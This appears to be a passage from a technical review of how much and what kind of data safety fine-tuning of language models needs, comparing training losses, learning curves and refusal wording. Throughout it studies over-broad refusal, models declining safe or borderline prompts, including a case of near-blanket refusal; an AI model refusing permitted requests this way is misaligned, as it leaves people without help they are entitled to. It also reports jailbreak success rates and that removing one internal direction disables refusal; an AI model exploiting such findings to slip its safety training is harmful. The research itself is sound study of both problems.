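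This pair of prompts is the only published evidence of blanket refusal, and the benchmark results are only partly consistent with it. The same model scored 2.5% on the instruction-following test, compared with 35% to 36% for BCO, KTO and DPO, and a model that refuses nearly everything would be expected to score that low. But such a model should also be hard to attack, and the GCG attack succeeded 98% of the time. The attacks may have broken a shallow habit of refusing, or the grader may have counted some generic statements as harmful answers, but in either case the model was neither safe nor useful.

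More data of the same kind would not have fixed this. GRPO trains on responses the model generates, so their number is limited only by the compute budget. The paper also develops f-GRPO, a version of GRPO for each divergence, and proves that with unlimited samples and a suitable link function it converges to the responses with the highest reward. If the reward model scores a stock refusal highest, further training brings the model closer to refusing everything. In the experiments, FDO, which trains directly on labelled responses, had higher average robustness than f-GRPO for all six divergences at both model sizes.

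Combining the two sources worked better. The paper's hybrid method gives equal weight to the labelled pairs and to the model's own scored responses. At 7B it raised the robustness score for four of the six divergences, including total variation, which went from 69.3 to 81.1. At 1.5B it raised the score for only two of them, and by less than 2 points each. A team short of labelled pairs might get more out of each prompt this way, at least with a larger model. However, the method doesn't add new kinds of prompts, and it needs a reward model, which took preference data to train. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead trains directly on safety data without a separate reward model.

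### Chi-squared as a brake

The losses above use chi-squared to measure the distance between good and bad responses, and training tries to maximise the estimated distance. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses chi-squared in preference training to penalise the trained model for moving away from the reference model.

DPO already has a KL-based penalty, which enters the loss through the implicit reward, β × ln z, where z is π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Chi-squared preference optimization replaces ln z with z + ln z, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. This is meant to prevent overoptimization, where a model drifts towards responses that the data barely cover and that score well only because of an error in the learned reward.

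The guarantee for this method depends on coverage, also called concentrability, which describes how well the reference model's responses represent the behaviour a team wants. The coverage coefficient is the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses from the desired model π. If a team wants the model to refuse 95% of harmful prompts, the coefficient is about 18 when the reference model already refuses 5% of them and about 90 when it refuses 1%. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is proportional to this coefficient and inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error. By this result, starting from the model that refuses 5% would take about a fifth as many examples as starting from the one that refuses 1%.

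The number of examples DPO needs depends on the worst-covered model that training could produce, even if the desired model is well covered. In an example constructed to show how DPO differs from chi-squared preference optimization, DPO's error with n examples is of order 1/ln n at any β, while the error of chi-squared preference optimization is of order 1/√n. At these rates, halving the error reached with 1,000 examples takes a million examples with DPO and 4,000 with chi-squared preference optimization.

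However, the guarantee is a poor guide to how large a refusal dataset should be. It assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, whereas developers often write refusals themselves or take them from another model. It also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences with rewards in a limited range, and the number of examples it requires grows as e^(4R), where R is the largest reward. If annotators prefer a refusal to a compliance 99.9% of the time, R has to be at least 6.9, and at that value e^(4R) is about a trillion. Annotators probably prefer refusals this strongly for many harmful prompts.

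The added chi-squared penalty can also work against refusal training, because teaching a model to refuse requires a large change in its behaviour and the penalty is designed to resist large changes. Suppose that the reward for a refusal is 1 higher than for a compliance and that the reference model refuses 1% of the time. With DPO's penalty alone, the optimal model refuses 95% of the time when β is about 0.13. With the chi-squared penalty added, β has to be about 0.01 to reach the same refusal rate.

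Huang and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, and reported how often its summaries won a comparison.

| β | Passes over the data | Chi-squared win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. DPO does worse than the other method when training is more aggressive. A team with a small dataset may well make several passes over it, and DPO seems to perform poorly in that case. But the experiment doesn't vary the number of examples or include any refusals.

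### Picking a loss for refusal data

The clearest advice from these results is not to rely on DPO alone for compliance-refusal data. DPO came last on average in the 2025 comparison and at both model sizes in the 2026 one. Those two studies share several authors and a dataset, but *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* separately reached a similar conclusion by analysing DPO's gradients.

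There is much less reason to prefer any one of the remaining losses. Reverse KL has the most consistent results, but they come from one paper and two models of the same family. BCO was close to the top in 2025 and in the middle in 2026. KLDO did well, but its lead over BCO is small enough that a team with a working BCO pipeline could reasonably keep it and work on better pairs instead. Neither comparison includes supervised fine-tuning, so a team using it has little basis for deciding whether to change.

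No result here supports collecting fewer examples for one loss than for another. A team that planned to collect 1,000 harmful prompts for DPO should still collect 1,000 for reverse KL. It should also measure false refusals before deciding that the higher robustness score is an improvement.

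## When a few hundred harmful examples are enough

Each comparison of losses used a dataset of one size. Other experiments train the same model on datasets of several sizes and record how often it complies with harmful prompts after each, which gives a learning curve. Most of these curves fall steeply over the first few hundred harmful examples and then flatten, at far fewer examples than the convergence rates suggest.

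### The first curves

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three pretrained models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, on 20,000 general instructions plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 harmful ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses to the harmful instructions, and most were refusals. Without these safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded unsafely to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Harmfulness scores from a separate grading model began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially.

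Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, repeated this recipe on four pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and counted the harmful responses to 518 test prompts. Averaged over the four models, 15.5% of responses were harmful with 100 safety examples, 5.2% with 300, 2.2% with 500 and 1.0% with 1,000. With 100 examples, the harmful responses were concentrated in hate speech, where 61 to 71 of the 178 prompts drew one, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 17 of the other 340 prompts.

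Their own method needs no refusals. It trains on harmful prompts with harmful responses and adds a penalty that pushes the model away from those responses. The penalty uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. Tokens are farther apart if they differ more in meaning, so the penalty discourages near-synonyms of a harmful word as well as the word itself. The exact distance is slow to compute, so training raises a lower bound on it. The estimation theory doesn't cover this penalty, because the earth mover's distance isn't an f-divergence and the penalty compares the model with the harmful responses instead of comparing D+ with D−.

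With this semantic loss, 1.3% of responses were harmful after training on 100 harmful examples, and 0.3% after 1,000. A simpler penalty, which only lowers the probability of the exact harmful response, left 10% harmful with 100 examples. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less fair, because the researchers tuned the penalty's weight separately for each dataset size. For Llama 7B, the weight was 0.83 with 1,000 examples and 9 with 100, so the total weight on harmful data hardly changed. The refusals in the supervised version apparently weren't given more weight when there were fewer of them, and repeating 100 refusals ten times might have narrowed the gap.

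In the same study, KTO training used the 1,000 harmful responses as undesirable examples and the general responses as desirable ones, but it did not make the models comparably safe. This may have more to do with the data than the loss. The desirable and undesirable responses came from different prompts, so a scoring function could separate them using the prompt alone, and no example showed a good response to a harmful prompt.

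Models refused more safe prompts as training went on, whether or not the data contained refusals. When Lu, Sinha and Varakantham plotted safety against refusals of safe prompts, models trained on refusals fell along the same curve as models trained only to avoid harmful responses.

### Results since 2025

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of DPO for this purpose. Its dataset, Egida, combines 2,949 harmful requests with about 20 jailbreak styles, ways of wording a request to get past a model's safety training. The team took four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, collected the prompts that drew unsafe answers from each, and paired every unsafe answer with a safe one from another model. This gave 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model. The test prompts used topics and jailbreak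 styles absent from training.

Attack success fell by 10 to 30 points, and three of the four models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 pairs. The fourth, Qwen 2.5 7B, improved steadily over the whole range. Model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

The team then trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The smaller Llama model did worse on open-ended questions, and the larger Qwen model lost about 10% on a set of general benchmarks at 100,000 examples. The researchers reached these sizes by adding unlabelled prompts from other datasets, so the composition of the data changed along with its size. Losses can also start below 10,000 examples, as Llama 70B gave worse open-ended answers and refused more safe prompts from about 2,000. Every preferred response in this dataset answers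 a harmful prompt, so the dataset has no examples of when to comply.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a response whose reasoning applied a written safety policy. The average share of unsafe responses on four tests fell from 64% to 10% in the smallest model and from 32% to 4% in the largest.

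The team filtered those 1,000 examples from about 530,000 harmful instructions it had gathered. Removing duplicates left 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 answered all of them, and GPT-4o gave full marks to only 2,368 answers. A team that writes 1,000 examples and uses them all can't count on the same result.

The same paper has the clearest evidence that more data can be nearly useless. Wang and colleagues trained each of two models on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset for reasoning models, and separately on 40,000. The larger set lowered the share of unsafe responses from 34% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 29% in the other. If this share is an error floor plus a term proportional to 1/√n, the floor is about 28% for the first model and 29% for the second, though two data points per model are too few to test that formula. Training the same models on 1,000 examples from STAR-1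 brought the share down to 10% and 7%, so using better examples reduced errors far more than adding SafeChain examples did.

Three papers from 2026 add measurements. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four pretrained models on 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. With standard refusals, compliance with AdvBench prompts was already 1% to 2% with 256 examples, so adding more could reduce it only slightly.

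*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) tested one dataset size, about 1,200 prompts. The researchers sampled 64 responses from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, then dropped the 2,607 prompts that never produced a harmful response, since there was no failure to correct. Training on the harder half of the rest reduced attack success on WildJailbreak, a test of long and disguised requests, from 11.5% to 2.1%. Training on a random half did almost as well, at 3.1%. Both versions also made the model refuse most safe prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

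Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) used the smallest datasets in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, adding 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts to a fixed set of ordinary instructions. Their model, Mistral 7B Instruct, had only weak safety training. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, it explicitly refused 6% of WildJailbreak's requests, and with 100 it refused 23%. On a second test, refusals rose from 8% to 45%. Both refusal rates were still rising at 100 prompts. Choosing prompts that were far apart in the model's internal representation helped a little; on WildJailbreak, 80 such prompts did as well as 90 random ones.

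| Study | Starting models | Loss | Harmful examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Pretrained, 7B–13B | Supervised | 100 to 2,000 | Harmfulness falls from 100, substantially by 500 to 1,000 |
| Lu, Sinha and Varakantham | Pretrained, 7B–13B | Supervised | 100 to 1,000 | Harmful responses 15.5% to 1.0% |
| Lu, Sinha and Varakantham | Pretrained, 7B–13B | Supervised plus semantic penalty | 100 to 1,000 | Harmful responses 1.3% to 0.3% |
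| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 7B–72B | DPO (divergence-type) | Up to about 6,400 | Attack success down 10 to 30 points, mostly by 2,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, STAR-1 data | Reasoning, 1.5B–32B | Supervised | 1,000 | Unsafe responses 32–64% before, 4–10% after |
| Wang and colleagues, SafeChain data | Reasoning, 1.5B and 7B | Supervised | 1,000 and 40,000 | Unsafe responses 33–34% and 29% |
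| Kim and Kim | Pretrained, 7B–9B | Supervised | 256 to 2,048 | AdvBench compliance 1–2% at 256, 0–2% at 2,048 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 3B and 8B | Supervised | About 1,200 | Attack success 11.5% to 2.1% (8B), 20.1% to 1.1% (3B) |
| Kang and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 7B | Supervised | 50 to 100 | WildJailbreak refusals 6% to 23% |

The last column mixes several tests and graders, so the rows can be compared only by the shape of their curves. Automatic grading also limits what we can learn from the low end of a curve. In the Egida study, the grading model agreed with human raters on about 78% of the responses the raters felt able to classify.

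DPO is the only loss in the table linked to divergence estimation, and none of these studies includes a curve for BCO or KLDO. The evidence that a few hundred examples are enough comes almost entirely from supervised fine-tuning, so it can't confirm or refute a convergence rate for divergence estimation.

### The number of examples for a yes-or-no decision

A different part of statistics predicts much smaller numbers. Suppose that the model only has to decide whether to refuse, and that it picks its rule from a fixed list of N candidates, one of which is always right. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of prompts gets n independent prompts right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any of the bad rules on the list fits all n examples is therefore at most N × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, the permitted chance of failure, gives

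n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million candidates, 95% confidence and a permitted error of 5%, n is (13.8 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 340. Reducing the permitted error to 1% raises n to about 1,700. The number of candidates matters much less, since a trillion candidates with a permitted error of 5% would raise n only to about 610.

The result depends on four assumptions:

- One of the candidates is right about every prompt.
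- Training finds a rule that fits every example.
- The list of candidates doesn't depend on the training examples.
- The training prompts and the prompts the model will face later are independent draws from the same distribution.

If no candidate is perfect, or if some labels are wrong, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Measuring the error of all one million candidates to within 5 percentage points takes about 3,500 examples, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 88,000.

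The n examples also have to include safe prompts, because otherwise a model can fit them by refusing everything. The STAR-1 and Egida datasets contain only harmful prompts, so low compliance with harmful requests is less impressive there than in the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, where the training data included 20,000 general instructions that a model could not fit by refusing.

Under the formula, the error for a fixed list should fall in proportion to 1/n, while a parametric rate would make it fall in proportion to 1/√n. The supervised results of Lu, Sinha and Varakantham cover enough sizes to test this roughly.

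| Harmful examples | 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harmful responses | 15.5% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Classification bound, a million candidates | 16.8% | 5.6% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Parametric rate, starting from 15.5% | 15.5% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% |

The measured error falls slightly faster than 1/n and much faster than 1/√n. Its level is also close to the bound, but that is a coincidence, because a million is an arbitrary number of candidates and a bound is only an upper limit. The rate at which the error falls is better evidence that the models were learning something like a yes-or-no rule. However, this is only one experiment, and the counts are small. At 1,000 examples, the four models gave 21 harmful responses in total, 14 of them from Llama 7B.

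The weak point in the argument is the size of the list of rules. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent so many rules that, by the formula, it would need about 1.8 trillion examples. Bianchi and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This left only about 2 million numbers to train in LLaMA 7B, but by the formula it would still need roughly 465 million examples. The bound can explain why a few hundred examples are enough only if something has narrowed the choice of rules before training begins.

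### What pretraining already supplies

Pretraining may reduce the effective dimension of the problem to one of the small values in the earlier table of sample sizes. If a pretrained model already represents whether a request is harmful, safety training only has to connect that feature to a refusal.

The classification bound shows how much this could help. If the rule assigns one of 256 possible weights to each of k directions in the model's representation, there are 256^k candidate rules.

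| Directions that matter | Examples for 5% error | Examples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 850 |
| 3 | 390 | 2,000 |
| 25 | 2,800 | 14,000 |
| 4,096 | 454,000 | 2.3 million |

Here the number of harmful examples needed grows in proportion to the number of directions, while the bound for KL divergence grows with the cube of that number. A few hundred examples would be enough for one to three directions.

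Kim and Kim provide the most direct evidence about what models learn in pretraining. They did no further training and only put three harmful requests with refusals, along with some ordinary questions and answers, into a pretrained model's prompt. Across three models and several styles of refusal, the models complied with between 0% and 7% of the requests in two sets of harmful prompts. Three examples can't teach a model what is harmful about malware, fraud and poison, so it must have learned most of that in pretraining.

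Bianchi and colleagues found something similar when they changed the form of a request. When told to write a reason why violence against women is a migrants' issue, a model trained without safety examples would do so. When asked whether it thought violence against women was a migrants' issue, it usually gave a safe answer. The model could evidently recognise the claim as objectionable, but it had not learned to use that ability when following instructions.

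Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that removing one direction from a safety-trained model's internal activity stopped it from refusing harmful prompts, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

Later work complicates the idea that safety depends on very few directions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes refusal with both a direction and a cone, which is the set of all positive combinations of several directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) removes the known refusal directions during training, so the model has to learn a new mechanism. A model can therefore have more than one way to refuse, though perhaps only after special training. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) also notes that LoRA consistently does worse than full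 fine-tuning, whereas LoRA should be ideal for teaching safety if safety depended on very few directions.

A single refusal direction also doesn't mean that learning to refuse is a one-dimensional problem, because earlier layers may combine many features to reach the decision that this direction carries. Kang and colleagues studied 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and found that 25 directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the model's representation of them. By the table above, 25 directions would require about 2,800 examples. But this number describes how jailbreak prompts differ from one another, and telling them from safe prompts might take fewer directions or different ones. Nobody has yet measured the effective dimension that the theory uses.

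The most striking results with few examples come from models that already had safety training, so a team building its first dataset shouldn't base its size on them. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses a single safety example to repair models that later fine-tuning has made unsafe. The paper attributes this to the update from one example pointing in nearly the same direction as the average update from many. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) keeps a model safe during later fine-tuning with only 10 to 20 examples. In both cases, the model had already learned to refuse from a much larger dataset.

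Repair can fail even with far more data. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) added 500 safety examples to a fine-tuning dataset in which about a tenth of the examples were apparently harmful. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model still scored 84.5 on one test of harmfulness, compared with 1 for the paper's own method. If there were about as many harmful examples as safety examples, the model was trained on contradictory examples, which violates the assumption that one rule fits all the data.

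### Test prompts that resemble the training prompts

The curves may instead be flat because the test is too easy. Many harmful test prompts are short, blunt requests, and so are many of the training prompts. A model that had learned to refuse such requests would score well after a few hundred examples, and more examples of the same kind would not raise its score because it would already be refusing the test prompts.

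Several results fit this explanation. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests written as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than the models trained on instructions did. If training had only connected an existing representation of harm to refusal, the grammar of the request should have mattered less.

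Harder tests also give much higher error rates for the same models. After 256 safety examples, Kim and Kim's Llama model failed on an average of 21% of prompts across four tougher benchmarks, compared with 2% on AdvBench. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham also measured attack success. With supervised fine-tuning, it was 70% after 100 safety examples and still 60% after 1,000, while with the semantic loss it fell from 63% to 20%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 46 prompts and a standard error of around 7 points, so the drop under supervised fine-tuning could be noise. On this test, supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 refusals did little to help the model resist attacks, even though that number looked like plenty on the plain prompts.

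The Egida results are the best evidence that refusal training generalises, because attack success fell on topics and jailbreak styles absent from the training data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of styles from one to twelve, and found that the amount of data mattered more than its variety. If models learned only to refuse prompts that resembled their training data, a wider range of topics should have helped more. But all four models had already been through safety training, so their ability to generalise may have come from that.

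Both explanations could be partly right if pretraining supplies a broad sense of harm and a small dataset attaches refusal to only part of it. To separate them, researchers could start from a pretrained model with no safety training, hold out whole topics and ways of phrasing a request, and plot one learning curve for familiar kinds of prompts and another for the held-out kinds. If the model is learning a general rule from features it already has, the two curves should fall together. If it is learning to recognise its training prompts, the familiar curve should flatten near zero while the other stays high.

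A test without fine-tuning would take less compute. Researchers could freeze the pretrained model, train a linear classifier on its representations of a few hundred harmful and safe prompts, and measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out topics. High accuracy would show that the features were there before safety training, but not that fine-tuning uses them, so the two learning curves would still be worth the extra compute.

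## Over-broad refusal and the number of safe examples

A few hundred harmful examples can stop a model from complying with blunt harmful requests, but the same training often makes it refuse safe ones. Neither the number of harmful examples nor the total size of the dataset reveals this problem.

### Two errors behind one total

Because D+ and D− contain the same mix of prompts in compliance-refusal data, the probability p(x) of a prompt cancels out of the density ratio:

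R(x, y) = p(x) × D+(y|x) / (p(x) × D−(y|x)) = D+(y|x) / D−(y|x).

This is why the divergence is an average over prompts, as noted earlier. If we group the prompts into harmful and safe ones, we get

D_f = w_H × D_H + w_S × D_S,

where w_H and w_S are the shares of harmful and safe prompts, and D_H and D_S are the average divergences between wanted and unwanted responses to each kind. This holds for every f-divergence. It fails if the good and bad responses come from different prompts, which KTO and BCO allow.

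Suppose a dataset has 1,900 harmful examples and 100 safe ones, and the error in each part is 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in that part. The error is then about 0.023 on harmful prompts and 0.1 on safe prompts. Weighted by each part's share of the dataset, these errors become 0.022 and 0.005, so the safe part contributes under a fifth of their sum, although its own error is more than four times as large. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, and the combined error is 1/√2,000 however the 2,000 examples are split.

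| Harmful examples | Safe examples | Error on harmful prompts | Error on safe prompts | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 0.100 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

A team with the first dataset needs 300 more safe examples to halve the error on safe prompts. If it kept the original proportions, it would have to collect 6,000 more examples, 5,700 of them harmful. If only 10 of the 100 safe prompts are borderline, they make up 0.5% of the data, and the error on them is even larger, at about 0.32.

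A model can therefore fit the data well overall but fit the safe prompts very poorly. Total variation, for example, is about 1 for compliance-refusal data. A model that refuses everything separates good from bad responses perfectly on harmful prompts but reverses them on every safe prompt. In the 1,900:100 dataset, the variational formula gives this model 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, out of a possible 1.

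Most of the experiments below use supervised fine-tuning, whose loss is also an average over prompts and so splits in the same way. The calculation assumes that the two parts are separate estimation problems. But in practice one model has to learn both, and training on harmful prompts can change its responses to safe ones.

### More refusals, fewer answers

If estimation error caused over-broad refusal, more data of the same kind should reduce it. Kim and Kim found the opposite for plain refusals.

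They took harmful prompts and responses from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and had a language model rewrite each response in three versions: the refusal statement alone, the rationale alone, and the statement followed by the rationale. They then trained their four models on each version separately. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered, by number of safety examples.

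| Model | Response in training | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 48 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale only | 71 | 75 | 71 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | Statement only | 56 | 48 | 43 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | Rationale only | 75 | 71 | 71 | 68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statement only | 50 | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rationale only | 68 | 68 | 60 | 60 |
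| Qwen2.5-7B | Statement only | 31 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rationale only | 65 | 66 | 55 | 54 |

With 256 plain refusals, the Llama model already complied with only 3% of AdvBench's harmful prompts, so more refusals could improve that result only slightly. Adding another 1,792 cut its compliance with safe prompts by two thirds. With rationales alone, compliance with safe prompts stayed near 70%.

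The other three models show a weaker version of this result. Their compliance fell by 10 to 15 points with statements and by 7 to 11 points with rationales, and Qwen lost 11 points either way. However, all four models answered more safe prompts after 2,048 rationales than after 256 statements. (Kim and Kim give identical figures for Llama and Qwen at 1,024 statements on every measure, which may be a copying error, but the trend doesn't depend on that row.)

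With 256 examples, the Llama model trained on the statement followed by the rationale answered 39% of the safe prompts, fewer than the model trained on the statement alone. With 2,048 examples, it still answered 35%, far more than the statement-only model.

Rationales may reduce safety slightly. On MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful prompts, the rationale-only models complied with up to 12% of prompts, compared with at most 2% for the statement-only models. Part of this gap may come from the grader. When GPT-5.1 graded the models trained on 256 examples, compliance was at most 2% for both versions.

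One weakness of the design is that it adds only harmful examples. The number of general instructions apparently stayed at 1,024, so the share of harmful prompts rose from 20% to 67%. The number of training steps also rose, from 200 to 480 at ten passes over the data in batches of 64. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports the same problem in its own data-scaling runs, where larger datasets also meant more optimisation.

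Suppose a borderline prompt has features that are equally common among the harmful and safe training prompts. The best estimate of the probability that it is harmful is then the share of training prompts that are harmful. That share rises from 20% to 67% as the dataset grows, so a model might switch from answering to refusing even though it has learned nothing new about the prompt.

But the rationale-only models had the same shares and number of steps, and Llama's compliance hardly changed. The share and the extra steps can't explain the difference between the two versions, so the wording of the responses must matter too.

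### Bias from the wording and the prompts

The statement version has shorter responses, which might have explained its results. To check, Kim and Kim trained models on only the first sentence of each rationale, which made the responses about as long as the statements. The Llama model then answered 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 48% when trained on statements. They varied the responses in other ways too, always with 256 harmful examples and the same Llama model.

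| Response in training | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Fixed refusal statement, then rationale | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then rationale | 55% |
| Rationale, then refusal statement | 60% |
| Rationale that avoids naming the requested action | 66% |
| Rationale | 71% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% |

The second row is the most surprising because the opening added there has nothing to do with refusal. A fixed opening seems to cause much of the over-broad refusal, perhaps because the model can learn to produce it whenever a prompt roughly resembles the harmful ones. A rationale about the illegality of counterfeiting is much harder to reuse for a question about balloons.

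Another experiment attached the refusal statement only to prompts containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with safe prompts about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with safe prompts about killing and stealing barely changed. Compliance with safe prompts about money also fell, from 60% to 42%, so the effect wasn't always so specific. Each word had only 50 test prompts, so individual differences are uncertain.

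*Think Before Refusal* (2025) raised the share of safety examples that include a reflection on the request from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. As the share rose, false refusals by Llama-2-7B fell steadily, and safety was unaffected.

These results are better explained by bias than by variance. Suppose the harmful training prompts include "How do I blow up a house?" and the general ones never mention blowing anything up. "Refuse requests to cause harm" and "refuse prompts that mention blowing things up" then fit the data equally well. More harmful prompts of the same kind can't distinguish the two rules, but a single safe prompt about blowing up a balloon could. The classification bound in the last section doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that training and test prompts come from the same distribution, and XSTest's prompts are rare in ordinary instruction data.

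Lu and colleagues explain how extra refusal examples can make over-broad refusal worse. When a training step makes the model more likely to refuse prompt x, its effect on another prompt x′ is roughly proportional to the similarity of their gradients, the changes in the model's weights that would alter its response to each prompt. They measured this similarity on 25 harmful and 25 borderline prompts. The similarity between the two groups was high from the start, and ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed it. Training the model to refuse a harmful prompt therefore also makes it more likely to refuse borderline ones. Refusals of harmful and borderline prompts rose together as training went on.

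A cleaner test would increase the amount of data while keeping its composition fixed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, training the same models on full datasets and on random subsets of 2,400 examples. The table shows the average false refusal rate over five tests.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3.5-9B |
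|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, harmful prompts only | 2,400 | 52% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, harmful prompts only | 19,000 | 49% | 40% |
| TRIDENT-Core, harmful prompts only | 2,400 | 48% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Core, harmful prompts only | 26,000 | 51% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful and safe prompts | 2,400 | 37% | 33% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful and safe prompts | 262,000 | 29% | 28% |

With harmful prompts alone, false refusals stayed about the same or rose slightly when there was eight to eleven times as much data. With both kinds of prompt, false refusals fell, but far less than they would have if they came from estimation error. At the parametric rate, 109 times the data should have reduced Llama's false refusal rate from 37% to about 3.5%. The same rough calculation as for SafeChain puts the error floor at about 28% for both models, although the larger datasets again meant more training.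 Still, most of the false refusals in this experiment seem to come from bias.

Wording can't be the only source of the bias. In the semantic-loss study described earlier, models refused more safe prompts even when their training data contained no refusals, and the blanket refusal under GRPO came from a reward model.

### The share of safe examples

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers tested the trade-off at scale by mixing increasing amounts of safety data into training. They measured false refusals on ordinary prompts and on 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. False refusals rose on both sets. With all the safety data included, they were still only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but much more common on borderline ones, so testing only ordinary prompts would have shown almost no problem. Bianchi and colleagues saw an early sign of the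 same effect that year, when annotators often preferred the XSTest responses of the model without safety training.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety. The larger model was also better at telling borderline prompts from adversarial ones, so it reached a better balance between unsafe responses and false refusals. A data mix that works for a large model might therefore leave a small one unsafe, and adding enough safety data to fix that might cause more false refusals.

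Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself, however. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-70B on 256 plain refusals, and it answered only 38% of XSTest's safe prompts, fewer than the 8B model did. When trained on rationales alone, it answered 75%.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, trained a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to benign requests, and varied only the amount of general data added. Raising the share of general data from 10% (about 200 examples) to 50% (about 1,800) reduced false refusals from 32% to 6%, but at 60% they rose to 12%. The model refused every harmful test prompt when the share was below 40%, and 88% to 94% of them at 40% and above.

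The tests are very small, with 34 safe prompts and 16 harmful ones. The rise at the end is only two prompts, and the drop in safety is one or two. The fall from 11 false refusals to two is more convincing, though each mix had only one training run. Menezes and colleagues recommend a general share of about 40%, but that figure is only a starting point for a team's own tests.

The quality of the safety data also affects the balance between safety and false refusals. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data used while fine-tuning three chat models on mathematics problems. Better safety generally came with more false refusals. But with one dataset, BeaverTails, a larger share made the models less safe. *DataRx* attributes this to noisy or low-quality examples.

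### Which safe examples to add

General instruction data keeps a model from refusing everything, but it contains few prompts near the boundary between harmful and safe. Zhang and colleagues built the FalseReject training set to supply such prompts. Its answers describe the safe and unsafe readings of each request, respond fully to the safe one and give guidance on the unsafe one.

FalseReject fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 of its own, a ratio of about 90:10. The comparison models trained on the general examples alone. Those examples must have included some refusals, because the comparison models were already safe on nearly all of AdvBench. Adding the FalseReject examples raised Llama-3-8B's share of useful responses to borderline prompts from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test and from 45% to 65% on the hard subset of OR-Bench. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share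 rose from 66% to 99% and from 53% to 77%. Neither model became less safe on the four tests of harmful prompts.

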